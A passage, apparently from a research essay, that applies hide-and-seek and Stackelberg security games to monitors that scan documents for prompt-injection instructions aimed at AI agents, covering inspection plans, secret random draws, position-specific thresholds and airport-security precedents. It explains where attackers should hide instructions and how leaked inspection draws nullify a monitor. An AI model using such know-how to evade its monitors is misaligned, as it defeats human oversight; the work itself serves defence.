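When the detection rate is very low, following the rule takes many inspections for little benefit. At a rate of 0.1 in the middle, the monitor would make 87% of its inspections there, and the attacker would still succeed 78% of the time, compared with 87% if there were no monitor. The operator would do better to improve the detector. Raising the detection rate in the middle from 0.5 back to 0.8 lowers V from 0.59 to 0.52 without any extra inspections.

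### When a segment needs inspecting every time

The formula for x can give an impossible answer. If detection is still weaker in the middle but the monitor can inspect two of the three segments, the formula gives V = 0.41 and a 104% probability of inspecting the middle.

Even if the monitor inspects the middle every time, it misses half the instructions hidden there, so an instruction in the middle succeeds with probability 0.85 × 0.5, or 42.5%. This is the value of the game, and the attacker always hides in the middle. To stop the attacker from moving, the monitor needs to inspect the front at least 25% of the time and the end at least 64%. Together with the middle, that adds up to about 1.89 inspections per document, slightly under the limit of two. Using the remainder wouldn't help, because even reading the whole document would leave the attacker with a 42.5% chance of success.

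Creasey proved that, in general, V is the greater of the formula's result and the largest value of vᵢ(1 − dᵢ). The second quantity is the attacker's best chance against a monitor that inspects everything. Once V has fallen to that level, only a better detector or a more resistant agent can lower it further.

### Turning probabilities into a list of segments

A monitor that can read only one segment can draw it at random using the probabilities in the plan. To read k segments, where k is more than one, it needs a way to pick k different segments so that each is chosen as often as the plan requires.

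When a monitor can inspect two of three segments, the easiest method is to choose which one to leave out. With a detection rate of 0.8 in every segment, the inspection probabilities are 47% for the front, 76% for the middle and 77% for the end. The monitor therefore leaves out the front 53% of the time, the middle 24% and the end 23%, and the attacker succeeds 33% of the time. For longer documents, *Hide-and-Seek Game with Capacitated Locations and Imperfect Detection* (Bahamondes and Dahan, 2023) gives an algorithm that turns the inspection probabilities into a schedule. The schedule uses at most n + 1 different sets of segments, where n is the number of segments, and assigns a probability to each set. A document in 50 segments would need no more than 51 inspection lists, however many combinations are possible.

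Creasey also solved a version in which several searchers choose their places independently, using the best probabilities for that situation. For the same code change, the attacker succeeds 40% of the time against two monitors that choose independently, compared with 33% when they coordinate. The rate is higher because the two monitors sometimes pick the same segment, and the calculation assumes that a second look finds nothing new. An operator who runs several monitors in parallel should therefore make one random draw for all of them.

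### From von Neumann's grid to hidden prey

John von Neumann introduced hide-and-seek as a mathematical game in 1953. As Bahamondes and Dahan describe it, the hider picks one cell in a grid of numbers and the seeker picks a whole row or column. If the seeker's choice includes the cell, the hider pays the seeker the number in it. Otherwise, the seeker pays the hider that amount. The cells have different values, much as segments have different follow rates. But the seeker never overlooks the hider in a cell it searches, and a single choice covers many cells.

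*Two-Sided Search Game* (Sakaguchi, 1973) covers imperfect searching, where the searcher can look in the right place and still miss the target. The target hides in one of several boxes, which differ in search cost, the chance of overlooking the target, and the reward for finding it. After every failed look, the target can move to another box. Creasey's solution builds on Sakaguchi's approach.

*Succession of hide-seek and pursuit-evasion at heterogeneous locations* (Gal and Casas, 2014) models a predator that checks k places for its prey, once each. If it finds the prey, a chase begins, and the prey's chance of escaping depends on the place. Losing the chase corresponds to inspecting the right segment but missing the instruction, so the capture probability corresponds to d. The game is the monitor's problem with v equal to 1 in every segment.

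Gal and Casas found that the prey's behaviour changes when the number of checks passes a threshold. Below the threshold, the prey hides in each place with probability proportional to 1/dᵢ, where dᵢ is that place's detection rate. This makes all places equally attractive to search. Above the threshold, the prey always hides where it is most likely to escape once spotted. The threshold is the lowest detection rate multiplied by Σ 1/dᵢ. For three places with detection rates of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8, it is 2.25 checks. The code example has the same kind of threshold at 1.89 inspections, which is lower because the follow rates are unequal.

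### Several items and limited hiding room

Bahamondes and Dahan extend the predator's game to many hidden items and give each place a limit on how many it can hold. Their example is a police force that inspects warehouses for smuggled goods. The seeker wants to minimise the expected number of items that it fails to find, and all items count the same. The solution falls into three patterns, which they illustrate with six warehouses that can hold 18 items in total:

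| Inspections and items | What the seeker does | What the hider does | Items missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 inspections, 7 items | Skips one warehouse, always inspects another and randomises over the other four | Fills the skipped warehouse and the one that is always inspected, and spreads the other items | 5.6 of 7 |
| 6 inspections, 6 items | Always inspects the three warehouses with the worst detection and sometimes the others | Puts all six items in those three | 4.6 of 6 |
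| 4 inspections, 10 items | Skips one warehouse, inspects a second 24% of the time and concentrates on the other four | Fills the two that the seeker neglects and one that it always inspects, and spreads the rest | 6.9 of 10 |

In the top row, the hider has many items relative to the seeker's number of inspections. The seeker never inspects the warehouse with the lowest product of storage capacity and detection rate, because an inspection there would find the fewest items on average even if the warehouse were full. The seeker always inspects another warehouse, because detection there is so poor that inspecting it less often would make it too attractive to the hider.

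In the middle row, the hider has few enough items to put them all where detection is worst. The seeker knows where they are but still misses most of them. It could inspect every warehouse, but it needs at most five inspections to keep the hider from moving items elsewhere, so the sixth has no effect. The same is true of the code change with inspections to spare.

The bottom row combines the two. The hider has enough items to fill the two warehouses where an inspection finds the least, and poor detection elsewhere limits what the seeker can achieve. After covering the places that matter most, the seeker has inspections left over and uses them on the better of the two warehouses it would otherwise skip.

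If only one item is hidden, the storage limits don't matter and the solution reduces to Gal and Casas's. Bahamondes and Dahan leave places of unequal value for future work, but Creasey's theorem covers this case for one hidden instruction. The problem is harder when several instructions are hidden in places with different follow rates.

### Sampling packets on a network

The closest older application is inspecting internet traffic. A network operator can open data packets and search them for malicious content, but this slows the traffic, so the operator can check only a sample. In 2003, Kodialam and Lakshman treated the choice of where to sample as a zero-sum game. *Game-theoretic Resource Allocation for Malicious Packet Detection in Computer Networks* (Vaněk, Yin and colleagues, 2012) describes the defender in that game as inspecting packets on the possible paths between one source and one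 target.

Vaněk and colleagues allow several entry points and targets that differ in value. At each checkpoint i, the defender inspects a share xᵢ of the amount of traffic fᵢ. The total inspected, Σ xᵢfᵢ, must stay within a budget that keeps the average delay acceptable. The attacker knows these shares and plans around them.

One example has three checkpoints with traffic of 5, 3 and 5, an inspection budget of 6, and two targets worth 2 and 6. Under the best plan, the defender inspects 86% of the traffic at the checkpoint guarding the more valuable target, 69% at another, and none at the third. The attacker still goes for the more valuable target and gets through about 14% of the time, so the defender's expected loss is 0.86.

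The model differs from text monitoring in two ways. It assumes a perfect detector, so an inspected packet never gets through. A packet may also pass several checkpoints, each with its own chance of stopping it, whereas an instruction in a document sits in one segment.

The traffic budget carries over well, though. Segments can have different lengths, and operators pay for tokens. Suppose segment i costs ℓᵢ tokens to inspect and the monitor can spend B tokens per document on average. The formula for x stays the same, and the ceiling becomes

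V = (Σ ℓᵢ/dᵢ − B) / Σ ℓᵢ/(vᵢdᵢ),

provided that no inspection probability has to exceed 1. The attacker hides in segment i with probability proportional to ℓᵢ/(vᵢdᵢ). Long segments become better hiding places because the monitor pays more to look there.

A searcher can catch the hider more often if the time limit applies on average rather than to every search. *A Normal Form Game Model of Search and Pursuit* (Alpern and Lee, 2018) solves an example with a strict limit of 7 units of time. Four places take 5, 3, 4 and 7 units to search, with capture probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.4. The searcher can check any one place, or both the 3-unit and 4-unit places, and catches the hider 5.2% of the time. If the 7 units were only an average over many searches, the searcher could reach 6.4%. The strict limit wastes time because a searcher who checks the 5-unit place has 2 units left, which is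 too few to search another place.

Extra time can also be useless under a strict limit. In another of Alpern and Lee's examples, the places take 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units to search, and increasing the limit from 5 units to 6 doesn't improve the searcher's chances. A monitor would therefore do better with a token budget it can move between documents than with the same limit on each one.

Random inspection also works only if the attacker has to choose among targets. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) describes a case where the attacker can attack every target at once. Inspection catches an attack half the time, but the penalty is too small to deter the attacker, so the attacker always attacks everything. The defender then gains nothing by randomising and should always inspect the most valuable set of targets its resources can cover. A monitor would face a similar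 problem if an attacker could fill every segment with instructions without any drawback.

### What happens if the estimates are wrong?

The monitor calculates its plan from estimates of v and d, and the attacker may know the true values better. The true follow rate at the front could plausibly be from 0.43 to 0.63, given the sampling error in the code review results.

The table shows how much this matters. It keeps the plan from the code example, with inspection probabilities of 2%, 48% and 50%, and changes one of the assumed numbers at a time. The attacker knows the true numbers and picks the best segment. The last column shows what the monitor could have achieved if it had known them too.

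| What is actually true | Attacker's success with the old plan | With the best plan |
|---|---|---|
| The estimates are correct | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| The follow rate at the front is 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| The follow rate at the front is 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| The detection rate in the middle is 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| The detection rate is 0.6 everywhere | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Underestimating the follow rate at the front of the text does serious harm, because the monitor leaves the front almost unguarded and the attacker can put the instruction there. Overestimating it worsens the result by less than a percentage point. The most dangerous errors are therefore in the segments the monitor has decided to ignore, where it also collects the least evidence about its mistake.

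An error in the detection rate does more damage when it affects one segment than when it affects all of them equally. If detection is weaker everywhere, the attacker succeeds more often, but the old plan is still nearly the best. The attacker's success rises from 52% to 65% when detection is weaker only in the middle. About 7 of those 13 points come from the weaker detector and would remain under any plan, and the rest come from reading the wrong segments.

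The inspection probabilities depend only on the ratios between the segments' follow rates, so an error that scales every rate equally doesn't change them. If a newer agent obeyed hidden instructions a tenth as often in every segment, the probabilities would stay the same and V would fall to a tenth of its old value. But these ratios can differ between agents, as the tests by Guo and colleagues showed for different kinds of source.

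These follow rates are also all too high, because they don't allow for the 13% of code changes that the Llama model approved even without a hidden instruction. A monitor can't prevent those approvals. Subtracting 0.13 from each follow rate leaves 0.40, 0.72 and 0.74. With these lower rates, the monitor never inspects the front and splits its inspections 49% to 51% between the middle and the end. So the 2% for the front could easily result from how the researchers counted successes, but the nearly even split between the middle and the end depends on that much less.

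A cautious monitor can use high estimates of v and low estimates of d. The attacker's success rises with v and falls with d, so the attacker can't exceed the calculated V if the true values are no worse than the estimates. In the code example, the upper ends of the confidence intervals for the follow rates are about 0.63 at the front, 0.91 in the middle and 0.92 at the end. With these rates and the same assumed detection rate of 0.8, the monitor inspects the front 9% of the time, the middle 45% and the end 46%, and V is 0.58. If the original estimates are correct, the attacker succeeds 55% of the time under this cautious plan, compared with 52% under the original plan. If the follow rate at the front is 0.63, the cautious plan limits the attacker to 58%, compared with 62% under the original plan.

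Setting d too low as a precaution also worsens the result. If the monitor assumes a detection rate of 0.5 in the middle when the true rate is 0.8, its guarantee of 0.59 still holds. But it inspects the middle too often and the end too rarely, so it misses the 0.52 it could have achieved. Measuring d more accurately is more useful here than a wide safety margin.

In principle, the monitor could learn the true rates from experience. Alpern and Lee also study a repeated game in which neither player knows the capture probabilities exactly. Whenever the hider escapes from a place the searcher has checked, both players lower their estimate of the capture probability there. A monitor rarely gets this feedback, because it usually doesn't find out when it has missed something. The operator can provide it by planting harmless test instructions in known segments and recording how many the monitor catches.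 These tests should include the segments the plan tells the monitor to skip, since ordinary inspections will never reveal an error there.

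## Why inspect at random, and what must stay secret?

An attacker who sends enough messages can estimate how often a monitor inspects each segment. The plan above allows for this, so the operator can publish the inspection probabilities. But the operator must keep secret which segments the monitor has drawn for a particular document.

### Committing first

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. *Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) surveys the version that security researchers use. A defender has too few guards for all the targets and chooses the probability of guarding each one. The attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guards are on a given day, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff. For a monitor, the segments are the targets and the inspections are the guards.

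The two players' payoffs don't have to be opposites. Sinha and colleagues give an example with two guards and four targets:

| Target | Attacker's payoff, guarded / unguarded | Defender's payoff, guarded / unguarded | How often the defender guards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 / 1 | 0 / −1 | 50% |
| 2 | −4 / 2 | −1 / −2 | 33% |
| 3 | −4 / 4 | 0 / −3 | 50% |
| 4 | −5 / 10 | −2 / −10 | 67% |

With these probabilities, the attacker expects a payoff of zero from every target, but the defender loses 0.5 on average from an attack on target 1 and 4.67 from an attack on target 4. The usual solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favour and picks target 1. The defender can usually make the attacker choose target 1 by guarding it slightly less often. If the players chose simultaneously, the attacker would spread attacks over all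 four targets and the defender would lose 1.32 on average, so here the defender gains by announcing the policy.

*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* proves that, with this way of breaking ties, commitment never leaves the defender worse off than simultaneous play. In a zero-sum game, the defender does equally well either way, by von Neumann's minimax theorem.

A monitor's game may not be exactly zero-sum, because some attackers want a flattering review while the operator worries mainly about stolen passwords. In theory, the operator could then steer attackers towards the targets that matter least. But this requires knowing what the attackers want, and a mistake could do a lot of damage, as target 4 shows. Treating the game as zero-sum is safer.

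### What the attacker gains by seeing the draw

The same intrusion-detection paper compares an attacker who sees only the defender's placement probabilities with one who sees the actual sensor placement. When the defender's loss is a fixed multiple of the attacker's gain, the defender never does better with a visible placement than with a hidden random one, and often does worse.

In the code change with three segments, the monitor inspects the front 2% of the time, the middle 48% and the end 50%. An attacker who knows these probabilities succeeds 52% of the time. An attacker who also sees each draw before hiding the instruction can do better. If the monitor has drawn the front or the middle, they hide it at the end and succeed 87% of the time. If the monitor has drawn the end, they hide it in the middle and succeed 85% of the time. The average is 86%, which is slightly worse for the monitor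 than inspecting the end every time, so leaking the draws removes the whole benefit of randomising.

If only some draws leak, and the attacker knows which, the attacker's success rate rises in proportion to the share of draws leaked. A leak of one draw in ten would raise it from 52% to about 56%.

In a network, hiding the draw also makes the attacker's planning harder. An intruder who can see the sensors can find the best route with a standard shortest-path calculation. If the intruder knows only the probabilities, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. An attacker hiding a single instruction in a text doesn't face this difficulty, because they only have to compare the segments one by one.

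### When only part of the draw leaks

The attacker needs to know only one good hiding place that the monitor will skip, not the full list of inspected segments. In the code example, learning that the monitor will skip the end raises the attacker's success to 87%. Learning that the monitor will skip the front raises it only to 53%, because the monitor almost never looks there anyway.

Information can also leak during the search. In *Optimal Hiding with Partial Information of the Seeker's Route*, the hider wants the seeker to travel as far as possible before finding the treasure. After seeing the first stops on the route, the hider may move the treasure once to a place the seeker hasn't visited. In an example with three places, where the hider sees the first stop and moving the treasure has a cost of 1, the leak raises the expected distance from 3.33 to 3.65. With six places and the same cost,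 it rises from 8.03 to 10.77.

These gains are probably too high, because the calculation lets the hider choose the new place as if the hider knew the rest of the route. The same paper has a more cautious measure, which assumes the worst remaining route for the hider. By that measure, the leak is worth nothing in the three-place example. More generally, the measure gives a leak less value when the penalty for moving is higher, or when the leak comes later, since the seeker has then ruled out more places.

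The paper also considers a seeker who expects the treasure to move and can change the rest of the route. With three places, the expected distance falls to 2.91, which is less than without any leak. But the seeker in this model can plan the rest of the route using the treasure's original location, and a monitor doesn't know where the instruction started, so the result doesn't show that a monitor can benefit from leaks. Even when moving carries too large a penalty to be worthwhile, knowing the original location cuts the expected distance to 2.41.

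How easily an attacker can move a hidden instruction depends on where it is placed. A sender usually can't change an email after delivery, but the owner of a web page can edit it at any time. If a monitor fetches pages one at a time from a site the attacker controls, the attacker can see the order of inspection in the site's logs.

### When to make the draw

The operator can avoid most of these leaks by having the software save a copy of everything the agent is about to read, divide it into segments and only then draw the ones to inspect. The agent must then read the saved copy, because if it fetched the page again, it might receive text that the monitor never had a chance to inspect.

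The draw also has to be unpredictable. Many ordinary random number generators produce a sequence that someone can reconstruct from the starting value or from enough past results. Cryptographic generators are designed to prevent this and are fast enough for the purpose. The operator shouldn't calculate the draw from the document with a public formula, because the attacker could do the same calculation before publishing the document. The operator also shouldn't use language models to choose the segments, because they are poor at making random choices.

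The monitor must draw a new random set of segments for each document. If it reused one set for a week, an attacker could discover which segments it doesn't inspect and hide instructions there for the rest of the week.

### Drawing exactly k segments

Systematic sampling with a random start is a simple way to draw k different segments with the required probabilities. The monitor lays the segments end to end along a line, giving each a length equal to its inspection probability. If the monitor uses its whole budget, the line has length k. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and inspects the segments that contain the points u, u + 1, u + 2 and so on, up to u + k − 1.

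As an illustration, take five segments with inspection probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4. These add up to 2, so the monitor inspects two segments:

| Random number u | Segments inspected |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 and 4 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 2 and 4 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 2 and 5 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 3 and 5 |

For example, if u is 0.35, the points 0.35 and 1.35 fall in segments 2 and 4. Segment 4 appears in the first two rows, which together cover 0.6 of the possible values of u, as required. The method never picks the same segment twice, because the points are one unit apart and no stretch is longer than one unit.

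Some pairs, such as segments 1 and 2, are never inspected together. This doesn't matter if there is only one hidden instruction, because the attacker's chance of success depends only on how often the monitor inspects the segment that contains it. Shuffling the segments before each draw makes more combinations possible without changing any segment's probability of being inspected.

The method assumes that the monitor can inspect any combination of k segments. Sinha and colleagues give an example where this kind of assumption fails. One guard can cover targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4, and another can cover 1 and 4 or 2 and 3. Their assignments always overlap on one target, so together they cover exactly three. A monitor that has to read segments in fixed groups faces the same kind of restriction, and would need to assign probabilities to whole combinations of groups.

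### When the attacker can try again

An attacker who succeeds only 5% of the time has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Drawing new segments each time doesn't prevent this, so the operator also needs to act against sources that the monitor catches.

Suppose that 5% of attempts succeed, the monitor catches 45%, and the agent ignores the other 50%. If the operator blocks the source after the first catch, the attacker's chance of succeeding before then is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.45), or 10%, even with unlimited attempts. If the monitor caught only 5% of attempts, the chance would be 50%.

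Sharing detections between agents can help even more. With the same assumed rates, an attacker who sends one email to a thousand agents can expect about 50 successes if each monitor works alone. If the agents instead open the email one after another, and the first detection removes the remaining copies, the expected number falls to about 0.11. Sharing helps only if the agents don't all open the email at once.

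Real attempts are rarely independent. Agents running the same model may all ignore the same text, so 20 identical attempts would be less dangerous than calculated. But an attacker who learns from each failure may have more than a 64% chance of success.

Blocking has limits too, because an attacker can open a new account and a false alarm can cut off an innocent sender. On a large platform such as GitHub, where strangers can post, the operator would usually want to block only the account that posted the text and keep the rest of the site available.

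Penalties can also discourage attempts. In an example from the intrusion-detection paper, the attacker gains 3 from an undetected attack and loses 1 from a detected one. The attacker gives up only if the chance of detection is above 75%. If they lost 3 when detected, anything above 50% would be enough. Sinha and colleagues describe audit games, which add a choice of punishment to the security game. Researchers have applied these games to checks on patient privacy in US hospitals. Someone who plants text anonymously on a web page is harder to punish, so losing an account may be the only penalty available.

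### Airports, air marshals and harbours

Security agencies have used these games for years. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to schedule road checkpoints and patrols with sniffer dogs. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, the 2008 paper that introduced it, explains that officers could override the schedule, but the program warned them if their changes made it less random. The US Federal Air Marshal Service has used a similar program, IRIS, since 2009 to assign marshals to flights. The Coast Guard uses another, PROTECT, to plan patrols in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and other ports.

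Before ARMOR, the police set up one checkpoint for a whole day and rotated it through the roads in a fixed order, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010). Anyone who watched for long enough could predict which road they would check on a given date. ARMOR's schedules moved the checkpoints during the day and gave more protection to the more important targets. The police also received money for extra checkpoints, so simply comparing security before and after would not isolate the software's effect.

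In the researchers' model, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR protected the airport better than six teams assigned uniformly at random. This result assumes that attackers behave as the model predicts, and it relies on experts' estimates of the losses from an attack on each terminal. Multiplying the defender's losses from successful attacks by four barely changed the schedules. The defender also did about as well when the attacker broke ties at random or in the most damaging way, instead of as the model assumes.

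Laboratory experiments provide some evidence about human attackers, though paid volunteers may not behave like terrorists. The volunteers played a game modelled on the airport's terminals, earning money by trying to steal gold guarded by pirates. ARMOR's schedules protected the gold better than uniform random ones in every condition, whether the players knew the guards' probabilities exactly or not at all.

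The evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, officers found firearms in seven stops at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR. Taylor and colleagues call this encouraging but "not conclusive", since nobody knows how many weapons got through. Nobody can count the attacks that people decided against, either. Turning the system off on some days to measure its effect would be "at best impractical and at worst unethical".

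The police had to keep only the day's schedule secret. The plan never included hiding the ARMOR software, which television stations and newspapers reported on. Experts regarded the publicity as a benefit because it could deter attackers.

Economists have tried to put a value on these programs. von Winterfeldt, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Centers of Excellence Landscape III*, give median estimates of the benefits after costs:

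| Program | Cost | Estimated net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS, air marshals | $1.8 million | $530 million |
| PROTECT, Coast Guard | $0.7 million | $35.5 million |
| ARMOR, Los Angeles airport | $1.1 million | $29 million |

They classified ARMOR's benefit as cost savings, so the $29 million is not an estimate of the harm from attacks it prevented. They write that estimating benefits was the hardest part of the work. *Retrospective Benefit–Cost Analysis of Security-Enhancing and Cost-Saving Technologies* (2020) examines the airport patrols and the air marshals in more detail. It also finds large net benefits, but its method assumes rationality, and it is very uncertain how much the programs reduced risk. The research centre that produced the 2022 estimates had also funded the work by Taylor and colleagues, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent.

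There is good evidence that these programs produce better schedules than simple alternatives in models and experiments, but little direct evidence that they prevented attacks. Operators of AI agents can more easily find out whether their inspections work. Taylor and colleagues contrast airport security with fraud detection, where attacks are common and companies can often identify their mistakes afterwards and test several methods on live data. Similarly, an operator can plant test instructions in a stream of documents and compare how well two inspection plans find them.

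### A proposal for overseeing AI

Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, propose using Stackelberg security games to decide how to spend limited oversight of AI. One of them, Milind Tambe, helped develop ARMOR. They suggest three uses:

- **Checking training data.** Companies pay people to compare a model's answers and then train the model on their preferences. An attacker among these people could submit misleading ratings, so an auditor would recheck a random selection, concentrating on the ratings with the most influence on the model.
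- **Evaluating models.** An organisation would divide its human experts and weaker AI reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law, according to how much harm a failure could do in each.
- **Assigning models to tasks.** A company with several models would decide which to use for each task, knowing that attackers may look for the tasks it gives to the weakest ones.

All of these involve an attacker who looks for the places that get the least scrutiny, though none involves searching a text for an instruction.

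Kim and colleagues support their proposal by citing savings of more than $100 million for the US government from earlier security games. That figure comes from the same line of benefit-cost research and has the same uncertainties. The proposal includes no experiments.

Kim and colleagues accept that attackers will seldom know an auditing policy completely, but assume that they do because a policy that withstands partial leaks should also work when less leaks out. This reasoning is correct in a zero-sum game but can fail when the two sides' payoffs aren't opposites. In the example with four targets, the defender loses 0.5 if the attacker knows the policy and responds as expected, but 4.67 if a less informed attacker happens to choose target 4.

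Kim and colleagues name several difficulties. The payoffs are hard to set because an auditor choosing which ratings to check has to estimate how much harm each corrupted rating would do to the finished model. The data are noisy and change over time, and raters may collude. For evaluations, the payoffs should reflect the risk of rare disasters rather than the average error, and there is no common way to describe the different mistakes that human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests make. Researchers also have few records of real attacks from which to learn how attackers choose.

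Even the targets can be hard to identify. An airport has a fixed number of terminals, but a language model can do an almost unlimited range of tasks, and some failures appear only when several steps or several models combine. Kim and colleagues also point out that a company would have to learn each model's weaknesses while using it, and that the payoffs could shift quickly. A monitor searching a document can at least list all the segments. But the follow rates can change whenever the operator updates the agent or an attacker finds better wording, so the monitor may have to recalculate its plan much more often than an airport does.

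## Should the threshold for suspicion depend on position?

An operator can't let a monitor flag everything that looks slightly odd, because every alarm interrupts the agent or takes up a person's time. The inspection plans above didn't account for these disruptions, and they were designed for a monitor that could examine only some segments. Many detectors need little enough computation to scan the whole text, and the operator then has to decide how high a segment's suspicion score must be before the monitor flags it. A lower threshold catches more hidden instructions but also flags more harmless text.

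False alarms disrupt legitimate work, cost money and make people trust the monitor less, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) points out. A detector with good overall accuracy can still be unusable if it blocks too many harmless prompts.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a monitor flags a document whenever at least one of its n segments scores above the threshold. If each harmless segment has a false alarm rate a, and the errors are independent, the monitor flags a harmless document with probability

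1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

As an illustration, a rate of 1% per segment gives these results:

| Segments in the document | Harmless documents flagged | Rate per segment needed to flag only 1% of documents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 400 | 98% | 0.0025% |

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) makes the same calculation for its detector, DeFuse, which scores a text in many small windows. A 2,000-word document has 402 windows, so a 1% false-positive rate per window would flag 98% of harmless documents of that length if errors in different windows were independent. With one window for every five words, neighbouring windows probably overlap and produce the same errors, which would make the true figure lower.

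DeFuse ranked documents well at every length, with an AUROC of at least 0.9996 for emails of 100 to 500 words and 0.9978 for texts of 2,000 words. But with the threshold fixed at 0.5, its false alarm rate changed with document length. The threshold therefore has to depend on length, whether or not it also depends on position.

Raising the threshold means missing more hidden instructions. Suppose the scores of harmless segments follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of segments with a hidden instruction follow the same distribution with its mean shifted to 4. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a 1% false alarm rate and misses 5% of instructions. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01%, as a document of 100 segments requires, takes a threshold of 3.72, which misses 39%.

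### Cutting the text into smaller pieces

Liu and colleagues tested whether splitting long documents into segments of a fixed number of tokens would improve detection. They flagged a document if the detector flagged any of its segments. For most detectors, smaller segments reduced the miss rate but greatly increased the false alarm rate. No detector achieved a good balance between the two at any segment size.

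More segments give a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. They can also make its miss rate look lower than it is. If the detector misses the instruction but flags a harmless segment of the same document, the test counts this as a successful detection. With 100 segments and a 1% false alarm rate, a detector that flagged segments at random would get credit for catching 63% of the poisoned documents. Counting any flag as a detection is good enough if the operator discards every flagged document, but not if the monitor removes only the flagged segment and passes the rest to the agent.

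### Deriving a threshold for each position

Let mᵢ be the miss rate in segment i, which is 1 − dᵢ. When the monitor scans every segment, an instruction there succeeds with probability vᵢmᵢ, and the attacker chooses the segment where this is largest. The monitor can lower mᵢ by accepting a higher false alarm rate aᵢ. If c is the cost of a false alarm relative to the expected loss from attacks, the monitor should minimise

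max(vᵢmᵢ) + c Σ aᵢ.

Suppose the monitor wants to keep the attacker's chance of success at or below V. It doesn't need to flag anything in segments where vᵢ is already below V. Everywhere else it should set the threshold so that

vᵢmᵢ = V.

If vᵢmᵢ were lower than V in some segment, raising the threshold there would reduce false alarms without giving the attacker a better option. The operator therefore only has to choose V. Lowering V adds false alarms, so the operator should stop when the next small reduction would do more harm through false alarms than it would prevent from attacks.

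With normally distributed scores and a separation of sᵢ in segment i, the threshold is

tᵢ = sᵢ + Φ⁻¹(V/vᵢ),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve below it. The threshold is lower where the agent is more obedient or the detector is weaker.

### An example with two positions

Suppose a document has one segment at the edge and one in the middle. The agent always obeys an instruction that gets through, so v is 1 for both. The separation is 2 at the edge and 1 in the middle, and the two false alarm rates can total at most 10%.

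| | One threshold | Equalised thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the edge | 1.64 | 2.34 |
| Threshold in the middle | 1.64 | 1.34 |
| False alarm rate at the edge | 5% | 1% |
| False alarm rate in the middle | 5% | 9% |
| Miss rate at the edge | 36% | 63% |
| Miss rate in the middle | 74% | 63% |

With a single threshold, the attacker hides the instruction in the middle and succeeds 74% of the time. Setting a separate threshold for each place, so that the attacker's chances are the same in both, lowers this to 63%. The total number of false alarms stays the same, but almost all of them are now in the middle.

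At equilibrium, the attacker hides the instruction in the middle 86% of the time. As in the code change with three segments, the attacker has to choose its odds so that the monitor cannot gain by shifting its effort elsewhere. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a similar result from arms control, where inspectors should put more effort into the areas where violations benefit the violator most, and violations are concentrated there too.

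### Why not just add a bonus to suspicious places?

An operator could use one threshold for the whole document and add a fixed number of points to scores in places that seem risky. In this example, adding 1 point to every score in the middle and using a threshold of 2.34 gives exactly the equalised result. This works because the follow rates are equal and the two bell curves have the same shape.

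In general, the right bonus depends on how many false alarms the operator will accept, so it has to be recalculated when that limit changes. If the agent obeyed instructions at the edge 20% less often than in the middle, the two thresholds should differ by 1.45 points when their false alarm rates add up to 10%, and by 1.20 points when they add up to 40%.

Setting a separate threshold for each place to equalize false alarm rates isn't enough either, because the detector may still miss more attacks in some places than in others. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests a detector that scores overlapping 512-token windows of a web page and uses the highest score for the whole page, so an instruction's position doesn't matter to the score. Its developers set separate thresholds for three versions of each page: HTML, simplified Markdown text, and the accessibility tree, a structured description that screen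 readers use. At the stricter settings, the false alarm rates were similar, at 0.83%, 0.88% and 1.24%. If the test contained equal numbers of attacked and harmless pages, as its paired design suggests, the reported accuracy implies that the detector missed about 3% of attacks in HTML and over 16% in each of the other two versions. Attackers can't usually choose which version an agent reads, but they can often choose a position or surface, and they could exploit a similar difference in miss rates there.

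### Who bears the extra misses?

Equalising the thresholds raises the miss rate at the edge from 36% to 63%. This leaves people less safe from attackers who can write only there, such as a stranger who can add a comment at the bottom of a page but can't change the article. The extra false alarms affect people whose harmless text is in the middle. If the positions are different surfaces, such as emails and shared documents, the missed attacks and false alarms may affect different departments or customers.

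The change also makes the monitor worse against attackers who don't respond to it. If instructions were split evenly between the two places, a single threshold would miss 55% of them and equalised thresholds would miss 63%. If some attackers know the thresholds and always pick the weaker place, while the rest choose evenly at random, equalising reduces total misses only when more than 43% of attackers know the thresholds. An operator who mostly faces copied attacks might reasonably keep a single threshold, although the few attackers who study the monitor may also do the most damage.

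The 10% allowance for false alarms needs its own justification. At the equalised thresholds, lowering both miss rates by one percentage point would add about half a percentage point to the combined false alarm rate. If one document in 1,000 contains a hidden instruction, the allowance is therefore right when a successful instruction does about 500 times as much harm as a false alarm. It is too generous for instructions that lead to flattering reviews and probably too strict for those that lead to stolen passwords. In 1,000 documents, the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms and have a 37% chance of catching the one instruction, or roughly 270 false alarms per catch.

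### Email filters for different employees

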